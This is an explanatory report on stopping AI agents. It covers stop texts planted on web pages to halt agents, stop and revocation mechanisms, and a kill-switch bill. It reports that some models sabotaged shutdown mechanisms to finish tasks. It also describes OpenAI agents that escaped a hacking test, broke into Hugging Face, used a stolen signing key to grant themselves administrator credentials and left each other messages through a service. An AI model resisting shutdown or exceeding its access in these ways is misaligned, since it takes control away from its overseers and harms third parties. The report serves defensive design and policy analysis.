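
### How a stop text resembles a forged reset

A model that obeys a stop text makes much the same mistake as a computer that accepts a forged reset, because both act on a plausible message without checking who sent it. This comparison is not from the KILLBENCH study, but the study's results for harmless tasks support it. Anyone who can put a suitable text in front of a GPT-5.2 agent can stop nearly all its useful work.

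A stop text can be easier to deliver than a forged reset. An off-path forger has to guess ports and sequence numbers before the connection closes, whereas someone who wants to stop the payment agent could write a sentence into an invoice days before the agent reads it. If an agent reads product reviews or public comments, anyone who can post one can reach it.

The analogy to TCP resets is weak because a model may not comply with a stop text. Ordinary TCP software applies a fixed rule, so a reset with an acceptable sequence number closes the connection every time. A model's response depends on the wording, the model and its other instructions, so an operator would have to test a stop text on each new model. A hostile owner can set up either kind of receiver to ignore stops.

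A reset closes a connection but leaves the task in the runtime's history, so the runtime can try again. A stop text leaves the connections open but, if it works, makes the model give up the task. The text also stays in the history, so a runtime that simply retries will probably show it to the model again.

### What developers ask of their models

Lee and colleagues present KILLBENCH as a measure of corrigibility. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Most goals would give a system a reason to resist, because it can't achieve them once it is off. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that would shut down when its programmers pressed a button, and wouldn't try to stop them from pressing it or get them to press it.

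By that definition, KILLBENCH measures something different, because a website's operator is not the agent's creator and normally not its owner either. An agent that abandons a harmless task because of a stranger's web page is easy to stop, but its creators may not want it to stop that easily. Soares and colleagues discuss the system's motives but leave open how the system would know that one of its programmers had pressed the button.

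Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules relevant to this question. Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for its AI model, Claude. The document covers the general-access models, but some specialised ones do not fully fit it. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asked Claude not to use illegitimate means, such as lying or sabotage, to prevent an appropriate principal from stopping an action or pausing the model, though Claude may object openly. A principal is a party whose instructions Claude is supposed to follow, such as Anthropic itself.

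The same version told Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message came from Anthropic, but to apply less scrutiny to requests for more caution than to requests to unlock behaviour. A request to stop is usually a request for more caution, so these rules seem to favour accepting many stops without proof.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for models that use good judgment "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), mentions a new principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and stopping. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also updates the chain of command, the rules for which instructions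 apply when they conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version close to the previous one in philosophy and practice. If so, text on a web page presumably still has no authority of its own.

Published rules are only a rough guide to what a model will do. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the October 2025 version of the Spec. In KILLBENCH, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its default configuration nearly always halted when a web page commanded it to, although since 2024 OpenAI had wanted its models to treat such commands only as information. The model had good reasons of its own to stop on the malicious tasks but not on the harmless ones, and it completed less than 1% of the harmless ones. The way the benchmark labelled the web pages may also have affected the result.

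### Obeying a stop without proof

The usual argument for obeying an unverified stop is that halting tends to be the cautious choice. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the order is genuine. Ignoring a genuine order would cost *L*, and obeying a false one would cost *D*. On average, obeying is cheaper if

*p* > *D* ÷ (*L* + *D*)

If the payment agent would send £10,000 to fraudsters by ignoring a genuine stop, and a false stop would cost £100 in delay, it should obey any order with more than about a 1% chance of being genuine. (The figures are only illustrative.)

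Some safety devices already work this way. Perez's example is the stop button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without permission. The danger is easy to see and stopping is generally safe. But people may press it too rarely. In February 2026, riders at a station in Massachusetts walked past a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Asking people to prove their authority first would add to such delays.

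Requiring proof could also give an agent an excuse to continue. A genuine operator may have lost its key, like the restarted router described earlier, and a model trying to finish its task could refuse to stop because proof was missing. Experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues suggest that an agent might disobey even with proof. In more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the standing instructions, which are supposed to carry more authority than a user's message.

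Perez cautions that such tests are stylised and that models often suspect they are being tested. In another benchmark, which used realistic and harmless situations, resisting shutdown was one of the rarer problems, at about 16%. The experiments therefore show that a model might misuse a demand for proof, but not that such misuse would be common.

The argument against obeying unverified stop orders is that a false stop can easily do more harm than ignoring a genuine one. If a false stop would cost £10,000 and ignoring a genuine one only £100, an agent should obey only if it is about 99% sure that the order is genuine. Agents that guard a computer network may be in this position, because an intruder would want to stop them first. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used its own agents as well as its security team to stop an intrusion by OpenAI agents that had escaped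 from a test. If the defending agents had obeyed any stop order they read, the intruders could have tried to stop them by writing one.

The probability *p* also depends on the policy. If people know that an agent obeys every stop order, more impostors will send them, and a smaller share of the orders it receives will be genuine. Router operators had this problem with resets, which were mostly genuine until someone had a reason to forge them.

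Stopping partway can do harm even when the order is genuine. Perez points out that suddenly shutting down a process plant may cause the release the operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff have to shut it down in sequence.

An order to stop may also come with other demands. The stranger who impersonated an agent's owner got it to delete its files and hand over its privileges, neither of which was needed to stop it. An agent that accepts unverified orders to stop should at least treat any other demands in the message as unverified.

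Under a 2010 repair to TCP, a receiver that gets a reset with a plausible but inexact number sends a challenge to the real other end before closing the connection. An agent could adopt a similar compromise for unverified stops by pausing at a safe point and asking its operator through a channel it already trusts, where the impostor would not receive the question. A false stop would then delay the agent only until the operator answered, although an impostor could repeat it many times. The agent would also need a rule for when nobody answers. TCP keeps the connection open in that case, but an agent that can spend money should probably stay paused.

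### Checking outside the model

The model doesn't have to decide whether a stop is genuine, though much of this argument assumes it does. South recommends separating the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which intercepts the request and applies the decision. The enforcement point may be a gateway or part of the service itself. It can verify a signature with ordinary code, so text on a web page can't change the result.

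Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by drawing on operating systems. A reliable security check must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and open to verification. They find that rules written in a model's instructions meet none of these conditions, so the check has to be outside the model. Perez adds that a model's resistance has no effect unless a program acts on its output. An operator can stop that program by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

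If the check is outside the model, the developers' rules can require less of the model. A model that doesn't resist being stopped has no need to judge the order or know who gave it. Anthropic's rule against using illegitimate means to prevent a stop works largely this way, although its reference to an appropriate principal again raises the question of who is asking. The model still needs to recognise a refusal, or it might treat the refusal as a fault and look for another way to make the payment. The runtime can help by putting a verified refusal in its own message, separate from the text that tools and websites supply.

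An enforcement point can only check requests that pass through it. According to South, agents that use a web browser as a person would can bypass organisations' API controls, and services can hardly tell them from human users. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let these agents sign their requests, so that a website could identify who runs them and set rules to block them.

Lee and colleagues regard stop texts as a stopgap for a similar authenticated channel, through which a website could state limits that agents must honour. That channel would protect cooperative agents from impostors. It would do less against the malicious agents in the researchers' benchmark, whose owners control the runtime and could leave out both the signature and the check. A website can refuse the requests it recognises as coming from such agents, and a stop text may stop some of the others, while seriously disrupting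 harmless agents that read the same page.

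## July to October 2026: whether cutting off an agent stops its work

An operator can cancel an agent's task, revoke its token and see its process exit, and one of the agent's actions may still take place afterwards. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give a worked case. Applied to the payment agent, it goes like this:

1. The agent sends an instruction to the payment service, which puts it in a queue and reserves the money.
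2. The bookkeeper notices a problem and asks the service to cancel the task. The service acknowledges the request, which under MCP's rules doesn't oblige it to stop the work.
3. An administrator revokes the agent's token.
4. The agent runtime exits.
5. A worker program takes the instruction from the queue and makes the payment.

The service had accepted the instruction before anyone tried to stop the agent, and the worker can finish the job without the runtime or the token. The payment is a late effect, an action that happens after the operator believes the agent has stopped. Breaking the agent's connections after the first step would not have stopped the payment either, because the worker doesn't use them.

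Each thing the operator saw was true, but covered only part of the work:

| What the operator sees | What it shows | What can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | The task's server accepted or attempted the cancellation | The underlying work, helpers' tasks, messages already passed on |
| Process exited | One process ended | Remote tasks, timers, queues, other credentials |
| Token revoked | The issuer no longer honours that token | Credentials derived from it, cached permissions, work already accepted |

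Cutting off one agent can also leave others running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an operator who terminates a supervising agent while the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen. It recommends passing the interruption down to the sub-agents and checking permission again at every privileged action, especially after delays and retries.

### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

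Late effects can also start inside the runtime. Developers often build a runtime on a framework, a ready-made library that schedules the agent's steps and provides controls for pausing or stopping it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested those controls in six open-source frameworks and counted four outcomes as violations:

- an action runs while the agent is waiting for a person's approval
- an action happens even though the person rejected it
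- an action runs twice because the framework repeats a step when it resumes
- an action takes place after the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout.

An action counts once the tool can no longer take it back, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. It is not a violation if a tool only keeps computing after a stop.

The frameworks do not formally guarantee all of this. Khan infers the standard from the controls' names, the vendors' documentation and an issue filed by one framework's maintainers. He calls the failures a mismatch with what operators are led to expect and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

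The tests needed no AI model. Each was a minimal program that used one control and logged when its actions happened.

| Framework | Action during an approval pause? | Action after cancellation? | Action after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
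| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before actions | Yes, from a worker thread | The action lands, then CrewAI reports the timeout |

The approval failures come from parallel work. If an agent starts two branches in the same step and one pauses for approval, the other keeps running, and a later rejection cannot undo what that branch did. Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause ran during it. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval.

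Whether cancellation worked depended on how the tool ran. Python can interrupt a coroutine, a piece of code that regularly hands back control, and coroutine tools stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. Python can't interrupt a tool on a separate worker thread this way, so the tool still acted after the caller was told that the run was over. JavaScript has no equivalent way to interrupt a running operation, so LangGraph.js failed even with coroutine-style tools.

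The frameworks differed most on timeouts. In the versions Khan tested, LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so he set one in the surrounding program. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had finished. OpenAI's SDK did not allow a time limit on a tool it could not interrupt, so the developer at least learns about the problem in advance.

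The cancellation and timeout results matter most for a network cut, because a runtime that loses a connection may well cancel or time out the work that depends on it. The results show that late effects are possible in these frameworks, but not how often they occur. Khan found two public reports of cancelled work that kept running, one for LangGraph and one for LlamaIndex.

He ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running programs that records each completed step. A tool that never sent progress signals to the engine completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. When the same tool sent regular signals, it received the cancellation and did not perform the action.

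### The 215 leaks

In Khan's largest experiment, 215 of 1,200 live runs (about 18%) leaked an action. All the leaks happened while the agent was waiting for approval. Nobody had cut a connection or cancelled a run, so the figure does not measure how often an agent keeps working after an operator cuts it off.

Four models each attempted three tasks 100 times. Khan picked the three from a set of ten because they tended to trigger the problem. It arises when a model requests a consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. A LangGraph program then put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another.

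| Model | Runs that leaked, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

Whenever a model requested the combination, the action ran during the pause. Khan acknowledges that the framework's scheduling makes this result nearly inevitable. The figure of 215 therefore mainly measures how often the models made such requests, on tasks chosen to elicit them.

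The combination seems rarer in ordinary use. On customer service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers, two models produced 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval, and none also included a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o requested two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches, and this pairing can cause the same failure.

### A gate outside the framework

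Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that controls whether each action goes ahead. Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key identifying the action and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if SoundGate has already released the same action. It holds actions that are waiting for approval and releases the rest.

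A worker thread can keep running after a cancellation, but SoundGate rejects its payment requests. Khan calls this "fence-on-cancel". When he sent the actions from the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none leaked.

As with the commercial gateways, the guarantee holds only if every action passes through the gate. Khan therefore also used operating-system rules that block a tool's process from reaching anything on the network except the gate, so a tool the developer forgot to connect fails with an error. Actions through shared files or memory need further rules. He checked the gate's decision logic with several formal methods, but these methods cannot show that a particular company has connected all its tools.

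If a tool cannot reach the gate, it must refuse to act. The agents that depend on the gate therefore stop if it crashes or is attacked.

SoundGate makes a stop effective, but Khan's model excludes the question of whether a decision really came from the operator. The gate can require an authentication code on approvals and rejections, although whoever installs it has to protect the secret behind the code and make sure that the right person uses it.

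SoundGate also cannot recall an action it has already released. In the payment example, the instruction left the runtime before the bookkeeper objected. SoundGate would have released it, and it would still be in the payment service's queue. Stopping it then requires a check at the payment service.

### A fence at the service

Zhu and Wang propose such a check, which they call a fence, together with a "cut" in the operator's records. Each grant of authority to the agent has a generation number. The cut raises this number, say from 7 to 8, and after that nobody can issue or extend a permission under 7. The fence is a rule at the payment service that sets 8 as the minimum. The service applies this rule at the last point where it can still refuse an action.

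The queued payment carries the number 7. If the operator only cuts the agent off, the payment service has no rule against that number and accepts the payment. Once the fence is in place, the service refuses the payment, even though the agent created the instruction before the stop.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces this idea to Google's Chubby, a system described in 2006 that lets programs take turns using a shared resource. A program given permission to use the resource sends a generation number with each request, and the server checks the number to confirm that the program still has permission.

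Zhu and Wang tested their design with 17 small cases. In the main comparison, a worker process confirmed that it had scheduled an action. The test program then sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged before submitting the action.

| What the operator did | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled and made the cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled, made the cut and installed the fence | 2 | Refused in both |

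The service also refused the late action after a restart and when the action came from a process that had opened the records before the cut. The other cases checked related rules, such as the rule that missing evidence never counts as a successful stop. All 17 cases gave the expected result.

The suite was very small and ran entirely locally. The service was a program that kept records, and its actions had no outside consequences. The comparison shows that the fence caused the refusals, because the action and the order of events were otherwise the same. It provides no evidence about how a real payment service or MCP server would behave.

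Zhu and Wang also prove that, under their protocol, a certificate of a completed stop is never false. Among other things, the proof assumes that:

- the operator has a complete list of the services, queues and routes through which the old authority could still act
- every protected action passes through a service that enforces the fence
- each service truthfully reports what it accepted before its fence was in place
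- the operator can account for every message between services
- the records survive crashes, and nobody can forge the signatures on them.

Messages in transit must be counted separately because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them.

If a service offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to check for remaining work, the protocol reports the stop as "indeterminate", however long the operator waits. From outside, a service with nothing left to do can look exactly like one about to make a delayed payment. The small firm in the example probably couldn't get a fence at its bank, so it could certify the stop only as far as the payment service.

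A fence doesn't reverse what a service has already accepted, so a payment accepted between the cut and the fence will still go ahead, and the service has to report it. The operator therefore has to reach every service quickly, whereas a forged reset has to reach only one end of one connection.

Fences can be more selective than shutting down the worker. In Zhu and Wang's case, the worker also handles jobs that someone else has authorised, and shutting it down would stop those too. With generation numbers, a job can continue if a separate, still valid authority covers it. The service has to make a fresh decision under that authority, so relabelling an old job isn't enough to keep it running.

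### A stop that reaches the receiver but not the gateways

A stop has to reach the machines that enforce it. The signed revocation notices described earlier can fail at this last stage even when every signature is valid. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a signed notice.
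3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent's calls.
6. No action gets through during a set period.

The test of the gap after the fourth stage used 16 cloud machines, eight of which were gateways. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent a signed notice to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the notice. A network rule then blocked one of them from passing it on.

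That receiver's four gateways kept accepting the old permission. They allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and each call created a file or a database entry. The other four gateways refused all 113 of theirs. The result was the same in 30 rounds on each of two separately built systems. No calls got through when delivery was normal or after the researchers removed the block.

In this case, cutting a connection kept the agent's access alive, because it was the connection that carried the stop.

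Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent based on GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. They revoked its permission just after its first tool call.

| | Normal delivery | Notice blocked after storage |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Resulting changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

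The agent made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them, so a clear refusal seems to have ended most runs quickly. But the agent succeeded in only 4 of the 60 test runs, 20 of which involved no revocation, so the experiment is better evidence of what the agent attempted than of what it finished.

Liu and colleagues chose which receiver to block and how many calls its gateways handled, which fixed the figure of 112 calls in advance. They did not measure how often such a fault happens in practice, so neither the 112 calls nor the 145 changes is an incident rate.

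Eight test cases examined what would happen if an operator declared a revocation complete too early. Only one was a completed stop. An operator who treated the revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it would have been wrong in the other seven, and one who waited for every gateway to confirm would still have been wrong in five. The cases were designed to include faults, but they show why an operator also needs independent evidence that no action got through.

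### Permission that lapses unless renewed

If the agent's permission had expired by itself, the four cut-off gateways would have stopped accepting its calls even without receiving a notice. Engineers call this kind of permission a lease. It expires unless the holder keeps renewing it.

*Nexus* (2026) presents a system for running agents on different kinds of machine and includes a small test of its directory, where entries had a five-second lease. Entries that the test program renewed every two seconds stayed available throughout, and the others had disappeared at the first check after five seconds. The test did not cover work in progress.

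*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies the idea to groups of agents. In its example, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents with tokens valid for an hour. If the operator shuts down the assistant, the sub-agents can keep changing code until their tokens expire. In the proposed design, the parent agent signs a short message, or heartbeat, every ten seconds, and a sub-agent must include a recent heartbeat whenever it identifies itself to a service. The service checks the signature with a public key it has already stored and the heartbeat's age with its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact another system.

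To stop the sub-agents, the operator stops the parent from signing. No stop message has to reach them or the services. Write *W* for the oldest heartbeat that a service accepts, *h* for the interval between heartbeats and *e* for the largest error between the clocks. The sub-agents lose access within

*W* + *h* + *e*

With a 30-second limit, a ten-second interval and a clock error of one second, a service can accept a heartbeat for up to 41 seconds. The interval adds to the limit because heartbeats carry the number of a ten-second period, not an exact time. A service accepts heartbeat 100 during periods 100 to 103, which last 40 seconds in total.

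In a test with five live agents and a 20-second limit on the total delay, the agents made 48 more tool calls in the 11.9 seconds after Deochake killed their parent, and none after that. Each such call could be a payment. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. Deochake describes the improvement as 90-fold, comparing 40 seconds with an hour, but it is about 7.5-fold compared with the five-minute certificates he also considers.

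The design also worked when an agent received text telling it to ignore authentication errors. The agent kept trying, but the services refused all ten of its attempts.

### Blocking the renewal

With a lease, the parent has to keep proving that the agent may continue, so nobody has to prove that they are entitled to stop it. Forged messages become useless without the parent's key, but blocking messages becomes more powerful. Deochake writes that a loss of heartbeats is "indistinguishable from revocation at the verifier", which here is the service.

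The table compares this with the other ways of stopping an agent. The comparison with resets is not Deochake's.

| Method | If a stranger forges the message | If a stranger blocks the message |
|---|---|---|
| TCP reset | The connection ends | The connection stays open |
| Signed revocation notice | The service rejects the forgery | The agent continues |
| Signed renewal | The service rejects the forgery | The agent stops |

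An in-path party can block renewals by dropping packets. If the renewals travel over TCP, an on-path party could keep resetting their connections. A single forged reset would achieve little, because the attacker would have to block every renewal for more than half a minute.

Sending heartbeats by several routes makes it harder for an attacker to stop the agent by blocking them. The operator can still stop it just as easily, by no longer signing heartbeats. A network cut lacks this advantage, because the operator has to close every route added to protect the agent from attackers.

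Accidental loss of heartbeats is a smaller problem. In Deochake's simulation, 0.15% of legitimate attempts failed when the network lost 10% of heartbeats, and a second route reduced this to 0.01%. Shortening the maximum accepted heartbeat age from 30 seconds to 10 would stop a revoked agent sooner, but in the simulation it raised failures to 1.11%. The simulation assumed that losses were independent, which isn't true when someone deliberately blocks heartbeats.

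Leases also depend on clocks. If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the 40-second delay becomes 70. *T-Lease* (2021), which presents a tamper-resistant lease, warns that an attacker who can change the time on the machine that manages leases can keep it from detecting that a lease has expired. Zhu and Wang therefore accept expiry as evidence of a stop only if the time source is authenticated.

A thief who copies the parent's signing key can keep producing valid heartbeats. The operator then has to tell every service to reject the key, which brings back the delivery problem that leases were meant to avoid. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware.

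Even a genuine heartbeat proves only that the parent is still signing, not that anyone has checked what the agents are doing. Deochake assumes that some other system or person will detect misbehaviour and stop the parent. Asking a person to renew each permission would give stronger evidence of consent, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad, lasting approvals. It also notes that a token can expire mid-task or remain valid after the task ends.

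### Why a lease still needs a fence

A queued payment stays in the queue after the agent's permission expires. If the service checked the agent's heartbeat only when it accepted the instruction, the worker can still make the payment an hour later. To prevent this, the service has to check the heartbeat again just before the payment becomes final.

Kleppmann (2016) describes a related problem in a critique of Redlock, a method for sharing locks between computers. A program can send a write request while its lease is valid, and the request can reach the storage server a minute later, after the lease has expired. If the server doesn't check the lease itself, it will accept the late request. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

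The problem is worse if another worker has taken over the job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* explains that a lease determines when the system may reassign work, but does not stop the old worker from finishing its own copy. In the payment example, both workers could pay the same invoice. The generation number prevents this because the service accepts only the current worker's number.

A lease limits how long an agent can keep starting new work if no stop message arrives, and a fence deals with work that a service has already accepted. Neither helps with a payment already sent to a bank that has no fence.

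A lease lets a stranger stop the agent by blocking renewals, and whether that risk is worth taking depends on what the agent does. For the payment agent, a lease is probably the better choice, because a false stop usually does much less harm than a missed one. If the agent defends a computer network, an intruder who can drop packets could switch off the defence in about 40 seconds without a key. A longer grace period would give the defenders more time to restore the connection, but it would give a revoked agent the same extra time to act.

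## July to December 2026: who may order a shutdown, and how the order is checked

A kill switch helps only if somebody notices the problem and decides to use it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had several ways to stop its own agents and used them late. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the response almost day by day:

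| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
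| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the Hugging Face incident, stops the tests and blocks outbound traffic from the research environment |

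### Switch, detection or decision

The switches worked fairly quickly once somebody used them. Responders took the software service offline the day they discovered what had happened to it, and stopped the tests within about a day of the 19 July alert.

On 27 June the monitoring also worked, and the responders identified the test causing the trouble. The delay came from the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI had an earlier warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is hard to say whether stopping that one test would have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI might have restarted it after a few days, as it did in July.

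Before restarting the tests on 7 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that agents had been using the software service to leave each other messages, or why that mattered.

From 8 to 19 July, the problem was mostly detection. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. A switch that acted in milliseconds, as a forged reset can, would not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI says the system-level guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe, but it had run the tests with some safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

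By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research models involved was shut down, but they had missed another version from the same family, which OpenAI shut down on 29 July. Revoking credentials also had limits. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials.

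This is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI was in an unusually strong position because it controlled the models, the runtimes and the network, so it could stop the agents without asking anyone. A government or another company would have had to ask OpenAI to act, or force it to.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced H.R. 9917, a bill to give the US government the power to order a shutdown. The text that Lieu published, *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), is date-stamped 13 July, so its drafters probably wrote it before they knew about the incident.

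The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The small firm with the payment agent would therefore be exempt, but its model supplier might not be. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

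A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the trained model from producing output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or switching an operation that depends on it to a backup.

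The company could use these controls itself at any time. The Secretary could order it to use them after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and the system hiding its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition is broad enough to cover fairly ordinary malfunctions.

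After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model and its records, tell users about the order and its effects as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. It must do all this "as soon as practicable", and the bill sets no deadline in hours. The Secretary must then verify compliance, for example through an audit or an on-site inspection, and report the incident to Congress. Independent verification is sensible, given that OpenAI's staff reported a complete shutdown six days before the last version was off. But the order covers only the AI system, so the company could truthfully confirm compliance even if a queued payment still goes through.

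The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in a federal appeals court in Washington.

After a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking the required controls and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine for disobeying would be nearly 15 times the revenue it would lose by shutting the system down. For a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its system, the same fine is less than a day's revenue.

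### Whether the bill would have covered the July incident

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face intrusion. The emergency power probably would not have applied, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. Lawyers could argue that the test ended at the edge of the controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in such an environment. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the exclusion could still apply.

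A second difficulty is that an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the intrusion. OpenAI had not offered that model to anyone and earned nothing from it, so the definitions, read literally, might not cover the company for it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available. CISA could close the gap for unreleased models when it updates the definitions.

Even if the bill had applied, the Secretary would probably have learned of the incident too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last of the models. Requiring working controls would also have changed little, because OpenAI already had them. The bill might have helped more if the prospect of explaining themselves to a regulator had made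 staff take the June alert seriously.

### Lawful and authentic orders

The bill's covered incidents include "Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a covered system. The bill does not limit this to the Secretary's orders, so an instruction from the system's developer or operator presumably counts too. Whether an instruction is lawful depends on who gave it and whether they had the right to. The bill sets no method for checking either, such as a required signature or channel, and doesn't say what a company should do about an order that looks false.

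This may not matter much for the company. Its lawyers can call the department on a number they already have, which works like TCP's challenge but would take minutes. The problem is harder when the company has to pass the order to its engineers, and perhaps to cloud providers and the owners of gateways. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to work out in advance how to contact whoever controls each mechanism, and those people will need a way to recognise a genuine request. CISA could set one in its rules, or in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill requires it to publish within 180 days.

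A verified sender is still not proof of a lawful order, as these invented cases show:

| Order to shut down | Does it come from the person it names? | Does that person have the authority? |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary signs an order after a covered incident and the required consultation | Yes | Yes |
| The Secretary signs an order although no covered incident has occurred | Yes | No |
| An impostor sends an order in the Secretary's name | No | No, because the Secretary gave no order |
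| The company's head of security gives the order by telephone, on a line nobody can verify | Yes, but the engineer can't check | Yes |

A digital signature would expose the impostor but wouldn't help in the second case, where the signature is genuine. The FCC's 2008 order against Comcast really did come from the FCC, but a court threw it out about 20 months later because the agency lacked the legal authority to issue it. Software can check a signature in far less than a second, but it can't decide whether a covered incident has occurred.

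By contrast, if the engineer in the last case refuses a lawful order because it lacks a signature, the refusal could itself count as interference with a "lawful instruction". The wording does not excuse someone who honestly doubted that the instruction was real, although the Secretary must consider a company's good faith when setting a fine.

### The Senate bill and California's order

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which is probably the Senate bill 5417 that Feldgoise and colleagues cite among recent kill-switch proposals. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Kennedy said the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using the switch.

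That avoids the question of how a company can check a government order and removes the danger of an official misusing one. But it leaves the decision with people in the same position as the on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June.

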